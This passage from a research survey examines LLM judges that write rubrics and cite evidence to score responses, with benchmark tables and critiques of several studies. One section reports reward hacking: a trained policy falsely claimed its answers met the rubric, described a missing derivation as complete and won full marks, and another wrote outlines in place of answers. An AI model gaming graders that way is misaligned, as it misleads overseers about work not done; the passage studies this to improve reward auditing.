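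The team read ten errors from each benchmark and concluded that the principles were right in most cases. The main problem was that the judge couldn't apply them to complex or specialised responses, although the weights sometimes caused errors too.

*RM-R1* (2025) describes a similar family of judges, which write a rubric and a rationale for each comparison. In its ablations, three parts proved indispensable: sorting tasks by type, starting from high-quality examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning. The paper also states that the judges faithfully follow their own criteria, but its evidence for this is qualitative. A better test would be to change one criterion partway through the judge's output, let the judge continue and see whether the verdict changes. The claim is also open to some doubt because Wang, Wang and colleagues found that an RM-R1 judge often gave flawed explanations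 for correct verdicts.

### Model-written rubrics and human ones

A judge could follow its own criteria perfectly and still be wrong if the criteria are poor. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of responses. For each query, two people independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. The judges compared each pair using no rubric, a rubric they had written from the query, or the human rubric.

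| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between own and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Guessing would score 50%. Some judges did worse because the team chose pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which model judges tended to reason badly, so the figures don't measure how often these judges fail on ordinary queries. The comparison between rubrics is more informative because everything else stayed the same. All five judges did better with their own rubric than with none, but the human rubric helped much more.

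More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Asking a judge to refine its rubric made almost no difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two of the human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

The model-written rubrics often left out what people thought essential. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from one language to another in "all the cases". This isn't feasible, and the human rubric required the response to say so. The model's rubric required the code to handle all cases, and to use particular software libraries and a coding style that the user hadn't asked for. Using this rubric, the judge rejected an honest, limited solution and accepted one that falsely claimed to be complete. Another user asked what 120,000 would come to after 30 years, but didn't give an interest rate. The human rubric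 required the response to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic using an assumed rate.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria directly, using several published methods of getting a model to write rubrics.

| Method | Criteria per query | Human criteria recovered | Criteria that matched no human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
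| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations. That label is too harsh because it would also cover a sensible requirement that the annotators left out. The more serious problem is that the generated criteria recover only a low share of the human ones. CheckEval did best, perhaps because people supply its broad headings.

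Newer models may write better rubrics, though Claude Opus 5.5 also added requirements from outside the task in Asgari and colleagues' experiments.

A reader who knew the subject could find these faults, such as the failure to mention feasibility in the rubric for the database question. The rubric is legible in that sense, but only if someone reads it, and hardly anyone will when every query gets a new one.

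Even with human rubrics, the best judge was wrong on about 15% of pairs. In one case, the judge wrote that a response failed an essential requirement, to provide complete code, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Combining the verdicts by formula could have prevented this.

### Giving the rubric to a second judge

Qiu and colleagues propose a test of a rubric's quality that they call transferability. One judge writes a rubric, and a second judge gets the query, the two responses and the rubric, but not the first judge's critique or verdict. The rubric passes if the second judge reaches the correct verdict:

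$$T(R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi(q, y_1, y_2, R) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*R* is the rubric, φ is the second judge, *q* is the query, y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> are the responses, and a* is the response people preferred. The questions are about images, so *q* includes a picture.

Their system, Proxy-GRM, uses this test in training. The first judge gains or loses a point for its own verdict, gains or loses another for the second judge's, and gets half a point for correct formatting. On one benchmark, adding the point for the second judge raised the first judge's accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2%. On a larger benchmark, the gain was only 0.3 percentage points.

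The team then gave the finished rubrics to three judges that had not helped write them. These are the results on the first benchmark.

| Source of the rubric | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | UnifiedReward-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 36.9% | 43.3% | 63.6% |
| Proxy-GRM, trained without the second judge | 52.3% | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| Proxy-GRM, trained with the second judge | 54.1% | 66.8% | 69.9% |

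The rubrics transferred, but training on verdicts alone produced most of the gain. The transferability reward added 0.4 to 2 points on this benchmark and somewhat more on another.

Passing the test on a single pair proves very little, because the second judge can see the responses and might have been right without the rubric. UnifiedReward-SFT was right 66.1% of the time with no rubric. An average improvement over that figure is better evidence, because it shows that the written criteria contain information that helps another judge find the preferred response, so they aren't empty or meaningful only to the judge that wrote them.

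Passing this test doesn't show that the first judge used the criteria. A rubric written to fit a verdict should pass easily, as long as the verdict is right. If the first judge prefers the formal ibuprofen response and writes "keeps a professional tone", the second judge will probably choose the formal response too. Training on this test could even encourage such rubrics, because the surest way to pass is to describe whatever distinguishes the better response.

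The experiment with the three other judges used the same responses. A stricter version would apply the rubric to new responses to the same query. A general criterion about drug safety should still separate good answers from bad ones, but a criterion chosen to suit one pair of responses probably wouldn't.

### A judge that can reject its rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara studied how poor rubrics affect a judge. They trained two small judges to reason before giving a verdict and had GPT-5 rate model-written rubrics from 1 to 5. They then compared the judges' accuracy with good and poor rubrics on 300 pairs that had at least one of each.

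| Rubric | Judge based on Tulu3-8B | Judge based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

This is good evidence that the text of a query-specific rubric influences the verdict, because only the rubric changed. It is weaker evidence about rubric quality, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one. A rubric could therefore be rated "good" partly because it indicated which response was preferred.

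Their system, C2, trains a judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. The training labels come from the margins described earlier. If the judge labels the rubric misleading, the system discards it and has the judge compare the responses without one. A separate model learns to write helpful rubrics.

The judge based on Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary reasoning judge and 75.6% for the same judge with rubrics from the untrained model. C2 was also much less sensitive to bad rubrics. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. Leaving misleading rubrics out of training lowered the score by about 3 points, more than removing either of the trained models did.

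Letting the judge reject a rubric makes the reward harder to audit, because the judge then decides without written criteria. The record has to show when this happened, or a reader will find a rubric beside a reward that it didn't influence. The judge also sees both responses when it labels the rubric, so it could reject a sound rubric that counts against the response it already favours. Kawabata and Sugawara report that weaker models may reject useful rubrics.

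### Going back to fixed rules

Query-specific principles can also be used to build a general rubric. *Auto-Rubric* (Xie et al., 2025) starts from 70 pairs of responses with known preferences. A model writes criteria for each pair and revises them until they lead to the right verdict. The method then selects a small set of criteria that covers most of what the full set covers, without repetition. ARGO similarly searches for a single rubric that matches a reward model.

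This deals with both of the auditor's main problems, because one person can read the whole list before training and the finished criteria can't adapt to new responses. Generalising may also remove some rationalisations, since a criterion invented to justify one verdict is unlikely to help with many others. But seventy pairs can't include every rare danger, and a general rubric may not cover interest rates or blood pressure tablets. On RubricBench, a version of Auto-Rubric with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge scored 56.8%, about the same as methods that write a rubric from scratch for each query.

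*RewardAnything* (2025) has the user supply the principles. The judge receives them in plain language along with the responses, and is tested on whether its rankings follow principles it didn't see in training. One user might want the shortest correct answer, and another a full explanation. Because the judge doesn't write the principles, it can't tailor them to a verdict. Changing the principle while keeping the responses the same also directly tests whether the principle controls the ranking, which accuracy on ordinary preference benchmarks can't show.

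### Counting the criteria

*ARCANE* (2025), which also generates rubrics for particular tasks, measures a rubric's legibility by the number and length of its criteria. This has some merit, since people read short lists more carefully. Shortening a rubric may also have little effect on accuracy. Liu, Yan and colleagues took an existing training set in which most rubrics had at least seven criteria, removed a few at random from each rubric, and retrained the reward model. Accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. But losing a criterion that matters only in rare, dangerous cases would barely change average accuracy.

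A count also doesn't reflect what the criteria mean, so a rubric consisting only of "is helpful" would get an excellent score. In the RubricBench comparison, TICK's rubrics were less than half as long as CheckEval's but recovered only half as large a share of the human criteria. TICK's would score as more legible, although a reader would learn less from them about what people wanted.

Nor does a count for each rubric capture the total amount of reading when every query has its own.

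### What an auditor can learn from the principles

Of the auditor's three questions, query-specific principles help most with what standard the judge applied, but only for one query at a time. A reader can see what the judge claimed to value and spot a missing requirement. If the rubric is query-only and the developer stores it before training, the reader can spot the omission in time to correct it. If the rubric is response-aware, different responses might have led to different criteria, so even a careful reader can't infer the standard for the next set of responses.

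The principles explain a response's reward little better than any other rationale written before the verdict. The experiments with good and poor rubrics show that principles can influence the outcome. But the judge may have chosen them to suit a preference it already had, and in DeepSeek's examples the final scores didn't follow the principles and weights the judge had written. Having the judge score each principle separately and applying the weights by formula would make the final score follow from them, but the judge could still choose principles that suit its preference.

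Principles written for each query are least useful for showing a developer what to change. Rewriting the principles for the ibuprofen question corrects the rewards for that question only, because the judge will write new principles for the next one. To correct a recurring fault, the developer has to retrain the judge or change the general instructions in its prompt, then check a new sample of rubrics for the same fault.

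## Requiring quoted evidence for each criterion before scoring

A rubric doesn't show why the judge answered no on a criterion, and the judge's rationale may leave out what decided the verdict. Some researchers have therefore tried to combine the two by linking every verdict to a criterion and a passage in the response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, says outsiders should be able to verify a scoring decision without relying on the judge's reasoning.

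For the ibuprofen response, such a record might look like this.

| Criterion | Verdict | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the interaction risk | yes | "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure" |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | no | none |
| Stays under 150 words | yes | none |

A pharmacist could check the first verdict in seconds. The other two verdicts have no passage to cite, because missing advice can't be quoted and length is a property of the whole response.

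### Writing the evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests whether a judge that has to write down its evidence first is harder to sway. Five small open judges each compared two summaries of the same document. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that copies sentences from the document. The researchers changed or removed the labels but not the texts, as in the label-swapping studies of GPT-4o and other judges.

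The study compared three protocols. In the direct protocol, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria-guided protocol added an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the locked-evidence protocol, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotes but no verdict. It then had to score both summaries from those notes, without adding to them.

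In one test, the judge gave a verdict with the labels reversed, then saw the labels the paper treats as true. The table shows how often it changed its verdict.

| Judge | Direct | Criteria-guided | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

The judges revised roughly 75–85% of their verdicts under the first two protocols and 5–22% when they had locked their evidence. Much of the difference comes from ties. With no labels, the locked-evidence judges called 82–94% of pairs a tie, which left little to revise. Those calls were usually right, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties.

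Ties don't fully explain the result, because locking the evidence also seems to have protected a correct verdict from an irrelevant label. The criteria-guided judges also called most unlabelled pairs a tie (71–84%), but this fell to 8–22% when the "true" labels appeared, and they mostly chose the summary credited to the language model. With locked evidence, the share of ties hardly changed.

It is less clear whether a locked-evidence judge can still recognise a better summary, because a judge that always answered "tie" would look just as robust. The judges nearly always chose a language model's summaries over much worse ones by the older programs, but the researchers don't report those results separately for each protocol.

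The revision rates may also measure more than the effect of labels. Under the direct protocol, Mistral chose the first summary all 1,000 times with the true labels and all 1,000 times with the reversed ones. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the true labels replaced the reversed ones partway through. The correction itself may have been enough to cause these changes, and no condition included a request to reconsider without new labels.

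### Criteria without evidence

The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, and measured how much more often the judges chose it.

| Change to one summary | Direct | Criteria-guided | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant text added | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| More confident tone | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

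Giving the judges criteria without requiring them to quote evidence before scoring made them more susceptible to padding and confident tone than giving them no criteria at all. The researchers suggest that criteria such as fluency reward an assertive tone. Padding could similarly be mistaken for completeness. A broad criterion may let the judge justify a preference it already has.

However, the criteria-guided prompt still asked for the verdict before the explanation. The judges could not work through the criteria in writing before they decided, so the result is weak evidence about a judge that answers a checklist and then combines the answers. The experiments also covered only summaries. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so small differences between judges may be noise.

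### When the judge can see only its notes

In the locked-evidence protocol, the scoring prompt still contained the document and both summaries, and only an instruction kept the judge to its notes. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) enforced the restriction by splitting the judgment into two model calls. The first took both responses and listed their strengths, errors and evidence. The second received only those notes and chose a winner. In a stricter version, separate calls assessed each response without access to the other.

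Singh tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as judges on 1,500 comparisons where people had preferred one response. The table shows how often the judges agreed with those preferences.

| Protocol | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Criteria and exact evidence, in one call | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Verdict from the notes only | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Verdict from separate notes on each response | 67.3% | 69.2% |

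Asking for evidence did almost no harm as long as the judge could still see the responses. Deciding from the notes alone lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, compared with asking for evidence in one call. It also made verdicts more likely to change with the order of the responses. Claude's changed in 18.9% of comparisons, up from 10.9% in ordinary judging, and GPT-5's in 15.9%, up from 8.3%.

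The lock changed several things at once, including the number of calls, so the experiment can't show which change made the results worse. Singh thinks the notes probably left out distinctions that the second call needed. Written evidence should therefore supplement the responses in the final decision, not replace them.

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Most of the paraphrase pairs had no winner, while every pair in Singh's experiment had one, so a protocol that makes a judge more cautious could do well on the paraphrases and badly on Singh's pairs.

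If the final call receives only the notes, the verdict can't depend on anything in the response that the notes omit. This gives an auditor a stronger guarantee than any ordinary rationale does, although a hidden preference may still have shaped the notes. If the final call also receives the response, it is more accurate but can ignore its own evidence. Xu's judges did something similar when they chose one side of a claim despite mixed evidence. In a further test, two judges reassessed, in a fresh conversation, claims where they had wrongly chosen a side, and recognised that the evidence was mixed for about two thirds of them.

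### Quotations that a script can check

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built the most complete version of a record that joins criteria to evidence. Their system, Rulers, scores essays, summaries and other short texts in three stages:

1. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, with rules about the evidence each item needs. The system freezes this checklist and stores a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text.
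2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from numbered sentences or paragraphs. A script checks that the quoted words appear where the judge says they do.
3. A regression, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts the results into a final score.

The hash lets an auditor confirm which version of the rubric the judge used, which solves a problem that came up when models repeatedly revised a rubric. The quotations let any reader see what the judge objected to. For example, the judge marked a student essay's control of grammar and spelling as partial and quoted the misspelled phrase "oppurtunity of a lifetime".

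A script can confirm that a quotation appears in the text but not that it supports the verdict. For the same essay, the judge marked "maintains an overall focused flow" as partly present and cited "for a few different reasons" and "In conclusion, I strongly encourage you to join". Both phrases are in the essay, so both passed the check, but they show very little about its flow.

A genuine quotation also doesn't prove that the passage caused the verdict. In the printed example from Rulers, each item's mark comes before its evidence, so the judge may have decided first and then looked for something to quote. Removing the evidence step lowered agreement with human scores by 0.02 to 0.05 on the four datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of those drops were no larger than the statistical uncertainty. The quotations are there mainly so that people can check the marks.

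The third stage makes the final score harder to explain. In the essay example, the regression takes eight inputs, including the essay's length and the judge's confidence, along with their squares and products. The judge gave the essay 4, 4, 3 and 3 on four qualities, an average of 3.5, and its final score was 4. A reader can check every quotation and still not know how much the length contributed. Even if the developer published the regression, few teachers could follow it.

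### Withholding credit when there is nothing to quote

Quotations can also expose reward hacking. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on science questions, using Qwen3-32B as a judge that answered only true or false for each criterion. One policy learned to state that its responses met the criteria. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it provided none, but described the derivation as complete and at least 7,000 words long and added that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this response full marks.

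A keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses from late in training. The team had the same judge regrade those responses with a new prompt that told it not to credit mere claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it accepted. They then removed credit where the quoted text was missing, only a heading, or only a request for an answer.

| Stage | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
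| Regrading under the new prompt | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

Nearly all of the fall came before anyone checked a quotation. Having to find supporting text may have made the judge more careful, or the warning about empty claims may have been enough by itself. The new prompt contained both, so the experiment can't separate their effects. As in Rulers, the judge gave its scores before its quotations.

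The rule about text that only asks for an answer matters because a policy can fill a response with relevant, quotable words without answering the question. In another training run, the policy wrote outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example of 100,000 writes", and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. A script that only looked for matching words would accept that line as evidence.

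The team used this regrading to measure the hacking, not to supply rewards during training. A policy trained against a judge that must quote evidence might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote. In the study of medical advice described earlier, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward. A quotation requirement might not stop that, because the judge could quote the name.

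### How often a single verdict is right

Linking each verdict to a criterion helps an auditor most if the verdicts are usually right. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often they are right, using RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 verdicts labelled by people. Each verdict applies one criterion to either a long research report or the full record of an AI agent's work on a coding task.

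The best judge on the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records, at 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, the human annotators scored about 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records, so the best judges did roughly as well as people, although the annotators' answers had helped determine those labels. The smallest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was barely above chance on the reports. These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because the team had removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

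The judges' two main kinds of error were accepting a response that met only part of a criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one simplified example, the criterion is that a coding assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses to paste a secret key and names the hidden rule that forbids it. The judge marks the criterion as met because the assistant protected the key. If the judge had to quote evidence, it would naturally quote the sentence that names the rule, and a reader would see that this sentence breaks the criterion.

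Strong judges also made different mistakes from one another. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding records, so a second judge from another developer could help to find doubtful verdicts. Running the same judge again helps less, since its accuracy improved with three to five votes and then levelled off.

### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

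Repeated votes level off because voting removes only random errors. Suppose a judge answers a criterion correctly with probability *p* each time, independently. The majority of five votes is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If the judge scores a criterion correctly 80% of the time, the majority of five independent votes is right 94% of the time. If the judge is correct only 20% of the time, because it usually misreads the criterion, the majority is right 6% of the time. Voting makes the judge more consistent in both cases, but in the second it also makes the wrong score more likely.

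In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, checked solutions to mathematics problems against a rubric and named the step that each criterion concerned, which is a simple form of pointing to evidence. The team had it judge ten solutions ten times each, and compared its judgments with those of human annotators on 100 solutions.

| | Agreement with itself | Agreement with people |
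|---|---|---|
| Is the criterion met? | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Which step does it concern? | 99.7% | 80.7% |

If the ten solutions were typical, random variation can account for only one or two percentage points of the judge's 10.7% disagreement with people. The rest is systematic, so repeating the judgement won't remove it. The judge was even more consistent about which step mattered, yet people disagreed with its choice about a fifth of the time. Some of the human answers may also be wrong, but seeing the judge choose the same step ten times would give an auditor little reason to think the choice was right.

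### Criteria with no passage to quote

Many criteria don't concern a particular passage. Rulers turned the essay rubric into a checklist three times. On average, six items per checklist needed only a quoted sentence, seven needed a paragraph and seven concerned the whole essay. For summaries, the mix varied a good deal between attempts, so the model was inconsistent about which criteria a quotation could support.

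Hong and colleagues ask for different kinds of evidence for different criteria. For a quality such as tone, the judge writes a short diagnosis and adds some representative quotations. If no passage can support the verdict, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the item for a person to review. This makes missing evidence visible, but the judge is again explaining itself in free text on the criteria where its standard is hardest to see. The grading prompt that Wang, Shi and colleagues used for their final results lets the judge mark its evidence as "whole response" and quote nothing, so a script has nothing to check.

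Evidence can also be too scattered for a single quotation. One quoted tool call could prove that a coding agent used a forbidden tool, but to confirm that the agent never used it, someone has to read every tool call. The coding records in RuVerBench average about 49,000 tokens.

Requiring quotes tests some verdicts much more than others. When a criterion requires something to be present, the judge must quote a passage to mark it as met but not to mark it as unmet. This suits training with a lenient judge, where the overclaim fraction rises because the judge accepts too much, but it doesn't help when a judge overlooks advice the response gives. When a criterion forbids something, the judge needs a quote only to report a violation, so a judge that misses a dangerous dose can pass the response without quoting anything.

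Quotations make the erasure test easier to run because they show exactly which passage to delete. When the judge answers no because something is missing, the auditor has to write the missing sentence and add it instead.
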